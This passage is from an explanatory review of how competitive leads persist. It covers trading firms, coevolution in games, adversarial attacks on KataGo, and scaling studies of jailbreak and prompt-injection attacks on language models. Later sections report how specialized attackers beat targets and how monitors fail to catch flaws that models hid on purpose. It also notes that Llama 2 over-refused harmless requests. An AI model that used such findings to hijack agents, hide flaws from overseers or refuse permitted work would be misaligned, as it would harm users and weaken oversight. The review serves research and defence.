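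Virtu's record suggests that scale helps a firm that can make more small, separate trades. Scale hurts a firm if it can grow only by making each trade bigger. There is less evidence that large firms win by spreading technology costs over more revenue. In 2014 the trading firm KCG had almost twice Virtu's trading revenue, but its fixed costs were 22.7% of that revenue, compared with 17.7% at Virtu.

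Speed has the clearest link to a lasting lead, but this lead depends on exchanges processing messages one at a time, so that being a millionth of a second ahead can win the whole prize. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders and match them in auctions at regular intervals, such as every tenth of a second. Traders would then compete mainly on price, and the fastest firm could lose its lead without any rival catching up.

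The effect of secrecy is harder to assess, because the firms that benefit most from it disclose the least. Baron and colleagues suggest that trade secrets, and contracts that stop staff from joining competitors, may help established high-frequency firms stay ahead. Lopez-Lira and Tang, by contrast, published the exact instructions they gave the model, so anyone with access to the model could copy the strategy. That strategy faded within about two years, while Medallion has lasted for decades, but the two differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence that secrecy explains the difference.

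## Experiments in games: self-play, coevolution and tournaments

Researchers can replay any pairing in a game thousands of times and let one side learn while the other keeps the same strategy. They can't rerun the last ten years of trading that way. Games also have an undisputed winner and fixed rules, so a lead that lasts in a game might not last in fraud or network security, where an attacker can invent a new kind of move.

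### Early experiments

Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list of numbers in order. For lists of 16 numbers, the best known network needed 60 comparisons. Hillis's networks stopped improving at 65, partly because most of them soon passed most of the tests, so the tests no longer separated better networks from worse ones. When he let the tests evolve too, rewarding those that exposed faults, the best network needed 61 comparisons.

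Hillis could tell that his networks were improving by counting comparisons. A chase has no such measure, because a pursuer's score depends on the evader. Cliff and Miller (1995) addressed this problem in *Tracking the Red Queen*, using simulated pursuers and evaders that evolved against each other. They used cross-play, which is the origin of the plots that Cartlidge and Bullock later collected.

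*Coevolving Predator and Prey Robots* (Nolfi and Floreano, 1998) applied the same idea to small wheeled robots. The predator had a camera, while the prey was faster but could sense only nearby objects. When Nolfi and Floreano matched the best robots of every generation against one another, later robots were often no better than earlier ones, because the populations kept dropping strategies and rediscovering them. In some runs, progress lasted longer when the prey also had a camera.

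They concluded that a population can sometimes do better with simple strategies that it can change quickly than with a complex strategy that works fairly well against everything. It can keep its position by gaining one narrow advantage after another, as a trading firm does when it keeps replacing its trading signals.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players build armies while seeing little of what the other is doing. Many of its strategies beat one another in cycles. An early attack beats a player who has spent everything on economic growth, a careful defence beats the early attack, and investing in growth eventually beats the careful defence. A program that trains only against its current self can cycle through these strategies.

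*Grandmaster Level in StarCraft II Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vinyals et al., 2019) describes a training method designed to prevent this in DeepMind's program AlphaStar. The researchers kept frozen copies of past players in a league, and the main agents continued to play against them. A main agent played more often against the old opponents it tended to lose to. For example, if opponents are chosen in proportion to the square of the main agent's chance of losing to them, an opponent that beats it in half their games comes up 25 times as often as one that beats it in a tenth. An opponent that always loses is never chosen, so almost no training time goes to abilities that are already secure.

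The league also contained exploiters, which did not have to be good all-round players. Some played only the current main agents and searched for weaknesses in them. Others searched for strategies that would beat the whole league. The researchers periodically reset exploiters to a starting point learned from human games, so that they would look for new weaknesses instead of refining an old one. The main agents then had to learn to counter the strategies the exploiters had found.

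AlphaStar reached a rating above 99.8% of ranked human players. Its opponents met it anonymously online, so they had no chance to study it over many games. The rating is therefore weak evidence of how AlphaStar would do against an opponent who had thousands of games to look for a weakness.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained attackers solely to beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human and learned mainly by playing against itself. Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its neural network on any position, but had no access to the network's internal settings.

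Their first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without look-ahead, by getting it to end the game too early. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20 days on one data-centre GPU, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that blocked this trick, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A new attacker trained against the repaired program found a different weakness. KataGo misjudges whether some large groups of stones that form a loop are safe from capture. Training this attacker took about 2,200 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, which is enough to make it superhuman. (A visit is one step of the search through possible continuations.) More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits per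 move, which would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer.

The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. An Elo rating based on games against people would put the attacker far below KataGo and predict that it almost never wins. In Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top picture, such cycles should be rare among players as strong as KataGo, so this one is an important exception. It shows that a program can be far stronger than every ordinary opponent and still have no advantage over one trained specifically against it.

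Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness. Even in games that it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, also learned the counter from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server in more than 90% of games. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. Without further training, the attacking program also won 6.1% of games against another superhuman program, Leela Zero, and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

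### What happened when the defender responded

In December 2022 KataGo's training began to include positions of this kind, in 0.08% of its practice games. The original attacker's win rate fell steadily, and by May 2023 it won none of 50 games against a KataGo limited to only 32 visits of search per move. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker another 1,155 GPU-days of training. Its win rate recovered to 47% against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, with a slightly different version of the same attack.

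*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) followed this contest for another year and tested two more defences. The table combines its results with the earlier ones and a figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI. The attacker in each row had trained against that version of the defender or a closely related one.

| Defender | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
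|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before it trained on loops | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo in December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo in May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Version trained through nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Each version of KataGo lost often to at least one attacker, but the rates do not show that KataGo became easier to beat between 2023 and 2024, because the attackers differed and had different amounts of training. In February 2024 KataGo's developer added positions from the latest attackers to its training, and the researchers still found a new attacker that beat the May version. They also found a weakness in the December version that was unrelated to loops. An attacker that used this weakness won 91% of games against KataGo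 at 512 visits, though it did worse when KataGo searched further. Training the attacker took 6% as much computing as training KataGo.

Tseng and colleagues built the nine-round defence by alternately training an attacker against the current defender and the defender against that attacker. They then played every attacker against every defender. With at least 16 visits per move, defenders usually beat every attacker from earlier rounds, while attackers did well against earlier defenders. Both sides therefore made historical progress, with little sign of the cycling seen in the robots. But the defender learned to beat particular attacks without fixing the weakness they exploited. The attacks varied in the size and position of the loop and in the stones around it, differences that hardly matter to a human player.

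A fresh attacker, with no access to the defenders from the middle rounds, then won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits. It had used less than 5% as much computing as the defender. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and further training no longer helped. The defence had made some attacks take much more computing, but it had not stopped them all. The last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536 visits, with about a quarter of the defender's total computing.

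These compute ratios are low because they compare the attacker's training with all of the defender's training, most of which went into playing Go well. Over the nine rounds alone, training the attackers took 18 times as much compute as training the defenders to beat them. A defender that sees each new attack can therefore learn to beat it with much less compute than the attacker used to find it. The defender still loses games until it finishes retraining, so its overall record depends on how quickly it detects an attack and how much it loses in the meantime.

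Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network, which analyzes the board by combining information from small local patches. They trained a new program using a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached roughly the level of the best human players, but a retrained attacker beat it in 78% of games. The original attacker, which had never played a program of this type, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The type of network is therefore not the main cause. A more likely cause is self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never encounter the positions it misjudges.

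A later design looks more promising, but it has passed only a test in which the attacker could not adapt. Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed the two network types in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*. On 24 recorded games by Wang and colleagues' attacker, the mixed network cut the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. KataGo's early training on loops had done even better against a fixed attacker, but the attacker overcame that defence after it was retrained.

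In all the KataGo experiments, the defender stayed fixed while the attacker trained, which favours the attacker. Tian and Rizoiu made the same point about studies of propaganda accounts. An attacker on the internet may not get millions of practice games against an unchanging copy of its target. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update while someone is probing them. Both they and Wang and colleagues suggest training against a population of varied opponents, as AlphaStar did, though this takes more computing.

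### Go in 2026

KataGo has since adopted transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the Go analysis company AI Sensei, reports that the new networks are significantly stronger at about the same speed and make fewer mistakes in complicated fights. But the older networks were also strong on average and could still be exploited, and Tseng and colleagues' transformer was as vulnerable as the older design. The only way to find out whether the new networks are harder to exploit is to train an attacker against them.

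In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked human Go player, beat KataGo two games to one. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report on the second game, describes terms that favoured him. He began with two extra stones, worth about 17 points, and had five hours of thinking time, then 30 seconds a move. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns.

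Shin adapted after losing the first game badly. He played a long opening sequence that settled much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, and avoided risky fights. He won the second game by 4.5 points. According to 강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, he won the third by 11.5. Both margins are smaller than his 17-point head start, so KataGo outplayed him in both games but didn't make up the whole deficit before they ended. His new plan let him protect a head start, but KataGo would still be a heavy favourite on equal terms.

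Shin needed a two-stone handicap to beat KataGo with conventional play, while the researcher who knew about the loops could give KataGo nine stones and still win. A specific counter can evidently make a much bigger difference than the gap in skill between the strongest program and the strongest person.

### Programs that evolve against their predecessors

Kumar and colleagues used Core War, a game in which programs on a simulated computer try to crash one another and be the last one running. Programs can overwrite one another's instructions, so a small change in the code can reverse a result. The researchers had OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 mini write and repeatedly revise programs, and kept the versions that fought best.

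The first experiment used fixed opponents. For each of 294 human-written programs, a separate search with 1,000 revisions tried to find a program that would beat it. Without this search, a program from the model beat only 1.7% of the human programs on average, and the best choices from eight attempts together beat 22%. After the search, 89.1% of the human programs lost to at least one evolved program, and 96.3% lost to or tied with at least one. But the average evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% of the human programs.

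The gap between 96.3% and 27.9% shows how much it helps to adapt to a known opponent. Someone who can see an opponent's program and has time to evolve a reply will almost always find a good one, while someone who has to pick one program in advance and stick with it will do badly against most opponents. The human programs in this test had the same disadvantage, since none of them could change.

Kumar and colleagues then ran contests of several rounds, each starting from one of 96 different programs. In each round, the model evolved a new program to beat earlier ones. The researchers varied how many of the earlier programs each new one had to face, from just the latest to the last ten.

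The winners beat or tied more of the 317 unfamiliar human programs as the rounds went on. One of the best beat 80% and tied another 4%. Nolfi and Floreano's robots often failed to make this kind of progress. The programs improved in this way at every length of history, even when each trained only against the latest winner. This may be because every search started with all the earlier winners, so useful code was never lost. The longer history mattered more for stability, since it produced the 77% drop in three-way cycles.

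Runs that started from different programs also came to behave more alike, while their code stayed just as varied. They seemed to be approaching one general way of playing well, perhaps because some tactics, such as running many copies of a process at once, work against almost any opponent given Core War's memory and rules. But the convergence was weak and visible only across many runs. By the researchers' fitted trend, full convergence would take an exponentially growing number of rounds.

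The experiment probably makes general programs look harder to beat than they are. Programs are frozen once they win their round, so later winners never face an improved version of an old rival. The human programs used for scoring don't change either. The earlier experiment suggests that opponents that could adapt would often win, since a search aimed at one program usually found another that beat it. The experiment also used one small model to write all the programs. Kumar and colleagues saw no significant gain from larger models in preliminary tests, but they did not run the full experiment with them or set a strong model against a weak one.

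### Tournaments between language-model agents

*CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) set strong models against weaker ones and let both sides adapt. Eight language models from 2025 wrote programs to play six games, including Core War, poker and a tank battle. In each tournament, two models competed for 15 rounds. Before every round, each model could read the records of earlier rounds and revise its program, but could not see its opponent's code. It kept no memory between rounds except what it had written in its own files. Each pair of models played ten tournaments of each game, for a total of 1,680 tournaments.

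Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first overall, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3. The table shows the Elo ratings for these three and for GPT-5 mini, a smaller model that came fifth.

| Game | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | o3 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BattleSnake | 1470 | 1339 | 1357 | 1369 |
| Core War | 1641 | 1199 | 1348 | 926 |
| Halite | 1408 | 1522 | 1576 | 1185 |
| Poker | 1248 | 1599 | 1277 | 1429 |
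| RoboCode | 1361 | 1409 | 1338 | 1217 |
| RobotRumble | 1423 | 1293 | 1309 | 1092 |
| All six | 1389 | 1360 | 1343 | 1200 |

No model led in every game. By the Elo formula, Claude Sonnet 4.5 should win about 68% of BattleSnake tournaments against GPT-5 but only 12% of poker tournaments. GPT-5 mini ranked second of the eight models in BattleSnake and poker but last in Core War. The overall order was statistically stable, since more than 98% of pairwise rankings stayed the same when Yang and colleagues resampled the results, but a different choice of six games could still have put another model first. The 29-point overall gap between the top two models is little help in choosing a model for one particular game.

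Leads also tended to last from one round to the next. In two-player Core War, the winner changed between consecutive rounds only 18% of the time, compared with 50% if winners were random. With six players it changed 48% of the time, but part of that increase comes from having more players, since a random winner would change 83% of the time. Over a whole tournament, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to gain ground and GPT-5 to lose it, so an early lead was not always safe, even between closely matched models.

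After losing a round, models seldom won the next one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won 71% of all rounds but less than a third of those that followed a loss, and o3 won 65% of all rounds but 26% of those after a loss. After five losses in a row, Claude Sonnet 4.5 won the next round less than 15% of the time, and every other model won it less than 10% of the time. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models cannot rethink a failing strategy.

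The recovery figures alone do not establish this, because a loss is also evidence that the opponent has the better program. Suppose a model learns nothing during a tournament. It wins 95% of rounds in the 70% of tournaments where it has the better program, and 15% of rounds in the rest, for an overall win rate of 71%. A round that follows a loss is probably from a tournament where the model has the worse program, so the model wins only 25% of such rounds. After five losses in a row, it wins about 15%. The real figures are close to these, so they fit a contest in which neither side adapts much. They would also fit one in which both sides adapt equally well and the better program stays ahead.

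The records of what the models did between rounds are better evidence of poor adaptation. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify these records and checked a sample by hand. For every model outside the Claude Sonnet family, more than 65% of rounds contained changes unsupported by the model's own analysis or testing. Models often based their explanation of a loss on the opening lines of a record that did not show the decisive moment. In 56% of rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked that its changes worked, while o3 did so in only about a fifth.

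More information did not reliably help. In a separate Core War test, Yang and colleagues let three models read the code their opponent had used in the previous round. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked at it in 99% of rounds and won slightly fewer rounds than before. GPT-5 looked in only 13%, and its win rate rose by eight percentage points. With just ten tournaments for each pair, these shifts could be partly chance, but they give no sign that a model can use its opponent's code to devise a counter. KataGo's attackers were able to develop one after thousands of GPU-days of practice against the same opponent, whereas the language models had at most 30 steps of work between rounds.

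Human programmers still had a clear lead over these models. The best model did not win a single round against one expert's program. Yang and colleagues also had four models climb ladders of human-written programs, from weaker to stronger, in Core War and RobotRumble, and none reached the top. The paper is inconsistent about how far they got. It calls GPT-5 mini's rank of 57 out of 58 in RobotRumble the best result, but also describes the ladder order as broadly consistent with the main ranking, which is true only if rank 1 is the strongest human program. On that reading, the best models beat roughly the weakest quarter of the human programs in each game. The models could revise their code after every round while the human programs never changed, but this advantage was not enough to make up for the models' weaker programs, at least for models from 2025.

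## Experiments that vary the compute or capability of attacker and defender

Tournaments like these compare particular models at one moment, so they don't show how a lead changes when both sides get ten times as much computing power or when one side switches to a more capable model. To test this, researchers repeat the same contest, varying one input at a time, and record how the attacker's success rate changes. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory, growing investment can help attackers first and defenders later, so researchers can check whether the success rate rises and then falls as investment grows.

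In almost all of these experiments, the defender stops changing before the attacker starts, as KataGo did. The results therefore measure how well a defence resists attack between updates.

### When both sides spend more on compute

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) trained language models as classifiers and ran automated attacks on them. These classifiers do much the same job as the shop's fraud detector. The study used two families of open models, Pythia and Qwen2.5. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Of the six classification tasks, four required ordinary judgements, such as whether an email is spam, and two required simple comparisons of words. A seventh task tested whether chat models would still refuse harmful requests. An attack counted as a success only if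 the model had responded correctly before it.

Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, attack success fell from almost 100% against the smallest Pythia model to under 20% against the largest. On spam, one model did worse than another with less than a fiftieth as many parameters, and on one of the word tasks size made no difference. Larger models did consistently better only on the refusal task. Howe and colleagues think this is because the models in that task had already been through safety training, and larger models learn more from each training example.

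The researchers defended the models with adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current model, added 200 attacked texts to a growing pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and normal texts. Five rounds cut attack success on several tasks from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds took it below 5%. But attack success rose smoothly as the attacker used more compute, even against adversarially trained models.

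To compare the two effects, they estimated how much compute an attacker needs per text to succeed 2% of the time, and plotted it against the compute spent on adversarial training. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances along an axis multiply compute by equal factors. A straight line on such a plot means that

attack compute needed = constant × (defence compute)^s

where s is the slope of the line. If the slope is 1, doubling the defence doubles the attacker's cost, and the success rate stays at 2% when both sides double their spending. If the slope is below 1, the attacker's cost rises more slowly than the defender's. The slope was below 1 for every model size that Howe and colleagues studied.

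Suppose the slope is 0.7. The table shows what happens as both sides increase their compute by the same factor.

| Increase in compute on both sides | Increase the attacker needs to stay at 2% | Attacker's surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5 times | 2 times |
| 100 times | 25 times | 4 times |
| 1,000 times | 126 times | 8 times |

The attacker can use its extra compute to push the success rate above 2%. To keep the rate at 2% against an attacker with ten times the compute, the defender would need 27 times as much.

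The slope shows which way the balance is moving, but not who is ahead. A defender spends compute on training once, while an attacker spends compute on each text and, at a 2% success rate, needs about 50 texts per success. Attacking a defence can therefore take too much compute to be practical for some time, even when the slope favours the attacker.

The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training. After a small change to the attack, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. No model size was reliably robust to a bigger change.

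### Why larger models could reverse the balance

Each model size has its own line on the plot, and the lines for larger models are higher because they take more compute to attack after the same amount of adversarial training. If a defender keeps training the same model, they move along one line, and the compute needed to attack the model grows more slowly than the compute used to train it. If they also switch to a larger model, they move to a higher line, and their overall path can have a slope greater than 1 even though no single line does.

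For example, suppose a defender switches to a model ten times larger. Each step of training and each step of an attack then takes about ten times as much compute. But larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach the same robustness. If the new model needs half as many rounds, the defender uses five times as much compute as before, and the attacker uses ten times as much.

This would be the shift in the defender's favour that Garfinkel and Dafoe's theory allows for, though Howe and colleagues predict it only if the trend continues beyond the model sizes they tested. They also count only the compute used for adversarial training, which in some of their tests was 0.001% of the compute used to train the model originally. A defender who moved to a larger model just for its robustness would therefore need far more compute than the plot suggests. A company that needs the larger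 model anyway would need little extra compute to gain the robustness.

### Expensive attacks and cheap ones

Much of the argument for larger models is that attacking them takes a lot of compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much compute several kinds of attack need. Most tests give every attack the same number of attempts, even though an attempt with one method can take many times as much compute as an attempt with another. The paper instead added up the arithmetic operations needed before an attack had worked on half of 200 harmful requests. The table shows the results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, in trillions of operations.

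| Parameters | Expensive attack: cost | Expensive attack: success in ten steps | Cheap attack: cost | Cheap attack: success in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 23 | 94% |

From the smallest model to the largest, the resources needed for the more demanding attack rose 20-fold, while those needed for the less demanding attack rose 2.8-fold. An attacker can choose the less demanding attack, so the protection gained from using the larger model is closer to 2.8-fold.

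Even the twentyfold rise is weak evidence of how hard the larger model is to fool. Each step of the more compute-intensive attack runs the target many times, so a target 14 times larger makes each step take up to 14 times as much compute. Extra steps account for the remaining factor of about 1.4, or slightly more. The less compute-intensive attack also runs a separate model to judge whether the attack worked. The compute for that model doesn't depend on the size of the target, which is one reason the total rises so little.

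An attacker may also avoid the higher compute requirement by developing an attack on one model and using it on another. When Ehghaghi and colleagues tried this, the attack succeeded on 15% of requests against a model with eight billion parameters, and extra compute didn't raise that rate much. They give the size of the model used to develop the attack as half a billion parameters in their results, but eight billion in their description of the set-up. If the smaller figure is right, the attacker used only the compute needed to attack the small model, but had a limited chance of success against the large one.

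They also found that a defender's own updates can make it more vulnerable. Tulu 3 is an open model whose developers released versions from several stages of training. After the first stage of fine-tuning, the three attacks succeeded on 31%, 42% and 50% of requests. After the last stage, they succeeded on 54%, 79% and 90%, although the attackers had learned nothing new. In another model, safety training cut one attack's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised another's from 36% to 67%. A company that updates a monitor to make it more useful would therefore be wise to retest it against more than one kind of attack.

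None of these attackers tailored its method to the defence. One that did would probably need less compute than the table suggests.

### The capability gap between attacker and target

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied the models rather than the compute, testing more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. The attackers were 22 open models whose refusals the researchers had removed, and the 29 targets included commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each attacker tried to get the target to comply with 50 harmful requests. The researchers counted an attacker as successful on a request if any of up to 25 attempts worked, and they scored each pair on the most successful of four kinds of attack.

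The researchers measured general ability by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The strongest attacker scored 62%. The best success rate against targets declined gradually as their scores approached 62%, then fell quickly above it. A sigmoid (S-shaped) curve explained 83% of the variation between targets after the researchers excluded four exceptions.

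For individual pairs they defined the capability gap as

gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

where a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, both as fractions. The middle of their fitted lines, with p as the success rate, is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

The table gives the success rates that this formula implies.

| | Target scores 60% | Target scores 70% | Target scores 80% |
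|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker scores 60% | 31% | 17% | 8% |
| Attacker scores 70% | 49% | 31% | 15% |
| Attacker scores 80% | 71% | 54% | 31% |

If attackers improve from 60% to 80% while the target stays at 60%, the share of requests on which the target loses rises from 31% to 71%. If both sides improve together, the share stays at 31%. This is the Red Queen pattern, but it follows from the assumption that only the gap between attacker and target matters, since no target in the experiment changed in response to an attack.

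The evidence on attacker capability is stronger than the evidence on target capability, because the researchers could swap the attacker while holding the target fixed. Swapping the target doesn't isolate capability as well, because a more capable target usually also comes from a developer who has put more work into safety. The only targets that clearly outscored the best attacker were commercial models, so the steep fall in attack success against them could reflect their capability, their safety training or both.

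The four exceptions suggest that safety training matters a great deal. Three early Llama 2 models and one early Llama 3 model resisted attackers that far outscored them. Panfilov and colleagues suggest that this is because Llama 2 tends to refuse too much, including some harmless requests, and because the Llama 3 model seems to have had adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. A defender can evidently resist more capable attackers, but in Llama 2's case this may have meant turning away honest users too.

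The researchers also assumed that a person scores 89.8% and used the formula to predict that human attackers will succeed less and less often as models pass that level. But a test score is a doubtful measure of attacking skill, especially for people, who can discover a trick on one target and reuse it on the next.

### Attackers trained for the job

The test score would also not reflect the strength of an attacker trained specifically to attack, as KataGo's opponents were. Panfilov and colleagues raise this possibility, though they note that such attackers have often done poorly against newer targets. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that OpenAI has since built, which does better. It was trained to find prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent follows them instead of its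 user's. Training it took about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of that kind.

The researchers compared GPT-Red with people and with OpenAI's general model GPT-5.5 in scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. With a single attempt, GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people, and it did better when it could test its attacks on the target first. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either the people or GPT-5.5. It also found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. A target's advantage over general models and human testers may therefore disappear against a specialized attacker.

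Wallace and colleagues also tested how much an attacker gains by learning from its failures. They gave the same model the same number of attempts, either independently or in sequence, with each response visible before the next attempt. Success rose with more attempts in both cases, but it rose further when the attempts were sequential, and this difference grew with the number of attempts. The earlier formula for independent attempts would not account for this gain.

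### Tests on newer models

The link between a target's general ability and its robustness looks weaker in recent tests. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models with planted instructions. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly every scenario, leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more robust, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was itself highly capable.

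These rates look much lower than Panfilov's partly because they count single attempts. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 25 attempts would be 12% against the most robust model and 89% against the least robust.

Successes against each model accumulated at a steady rate throughout the competition, so the participants as a group did not get noticeably better at attacking unchanging targets. But they had only a few weeks, their experience varied, and they could switch between models and scenarios, so some individuals may well have improved.

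*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo et al., 2026) ran a fixed set of attacks on 19 models working as agents, from small open models to GPT-5.4. Success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across models. Their correlation with MMLU-Pro scores was −0.28, so MMLU-Pro, which predicted success well in Panfilov and colleagues' study, accounts for only about 8% of the variation here. With 19 models, a correlation of that size could easily be due to chance.

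The difference may come partly from the task. An agent that gives up early may never reach the planted text, which would make some weak models look robust. Consistent with this, attacks tended to succeed more often against models that took more steps on ordinary tasks. In a subset of cases where attacks had done especially well, adding protective instructions without changing the models cut the average attack success rate from 58% to 14%, though some models became less useful.

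*Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, a 2025 study of ten models, also found large differences between similar models. Attacks on six of the ten succeeded for at least 96% of harmful requests. They succeeded at least 97% of the time against both the smallest model, with 12 billion parameters, and the largest, with a trillion. The most resistant model was a version of the largest that reasons before it answers, so how a model uses its compute may matter more than its size.

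*AgentPerturb* (2026) measured how much agents' performance dropped when something disturbed their work, but no attacker adapted to them. The three most capable models lost less than half as much performance as the others on average. But two versions of DeepSeek V4 scored one point apart in general ability, and one lost more than ten times as much performance as the other on one set of tasks.

A defender can also improve quickly. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for attacks on models that use a web browser. Attacks worked in 49.36% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but in only 1.29% against its successor, Sonnet 4.6. If each scenario is a game, that is a gain of about 750 Elo points in one generation, far more than one would expect from a modest rise in general ability. These figures do not measure how much of the gain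 would remain once attackers had studied the new model.

Overall, the newer results support Panfilov and colleagues' finding that better attackers do more damage, but they give much less support to the idea that greater capability alone makes a target safe.

### When a monitor's lead grows or shrinks

A monitor has to recognise what another system is doing, which may take different skills from resisting an attack. Engels and colleagues used the ratings described earlier to study monitors, with a separate rating for each role. Each rating is flat at low and high levels of general ability, and in between it rises by m points for each point of general ability.

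They checked this shape with a simple counting game that has a known best strategy. The weak models all played about equally badly. Above that level, more capable models played better, until the strongest models played the best strategy and could not improve further.

The slope m matters most for whether a lead lasts. If both sides gain the same amount of general ability and neither is on a flat part of its line,

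change in overseer's lead = (overseer's m − overseen system's m) × gain in ability

For example, if the overseer's slope is 0.6 and its opponent's is 0.4, a shared gain of 200 points increases the overseer's lead by 40 points, while reversing the slopes reduces it by 40.

The researchers estimated these slopes in four games. In Mafia, five players act as overseers and try to identify a hidden opponent through discussion and voting. More able models did better in both roles, but the slope was steeper for the overseers, so they benefit when both sides improve equally. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a third judges which is right. More able judges did better, but the debaters' ability hardly affected the outcome.

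A game that simulates an AI company gave a similar result to Debate. The opposite happened when the overseer had to find flaws that another model had deliberately hidden in a computer program. The overseer started with an advantage, but its performance barely improved with capability, while the other model's improved steeply. More capable models won more often at hiding flaws because more of their altered programs worked. The overseer caught about the same share of the working programs whichever model had written them, so its losses might level off once nearly all the programs work.

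The fitted lines also give success rates for an overseer whose general ability is far below that of the system it oversees, by 400 points. The rates are 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia and about 10% in each of the other two games. The Debate rate is barely better than guessing, because a judge who guesses is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) nonetheless cites these rates as evidence that debate does best.

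The 400-point rates are also extrapolations, because the 14 models in the study spanned only 274 points of general ability. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025. The study measured general ability by people's votes on which chatbot gave the better answer, and those votes depend on style as well as skill. The models only played the roles the researchers gave them and did not learn from one game to the next.

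### Overseeing a stronger system in steps

If a 400-point gap is too wide for one overseer, a chain of overseers might work. For example, a trusted model first checks a model that is 200 points stronger. If the check succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and checks another model 200 points stronger than itself. The 400-point rates above already assume the best number of steps for each game.

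Engels and colleagues work out when such a chain helps. If both slopes are 1, the chance that all n steps succeed is

[1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − B)/400))]^n

where G is the total gap in general ability. B is the overseer's built-in advantage, the number of rating points by which the game favours it when both sides are equally able. With a B of 400, an overseer would beat an equally able opponent 91% of the time.

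| | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400-point gap, no built-in advantage | 9% | 6% | 3% | 2% |
| 400-point gap, 400-point advantage | 50% | 58% | 56% | 52% |
| 800-point gap, 400-point advantage | 9% | 25% | 32% | 33% |

Without a built-in advantage for the overseer, adding steps lowers its chance of success. Two smaller steps are each easier than one large one, but the overseer still loses each more often than not and has to win both. With a 400-point advantage, two steps work better than one, but with more than two, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of easier steps. More steps are worthwhile when the gap is wider, though even the best chain across an 800-point gap fails about two-thirds of the time.

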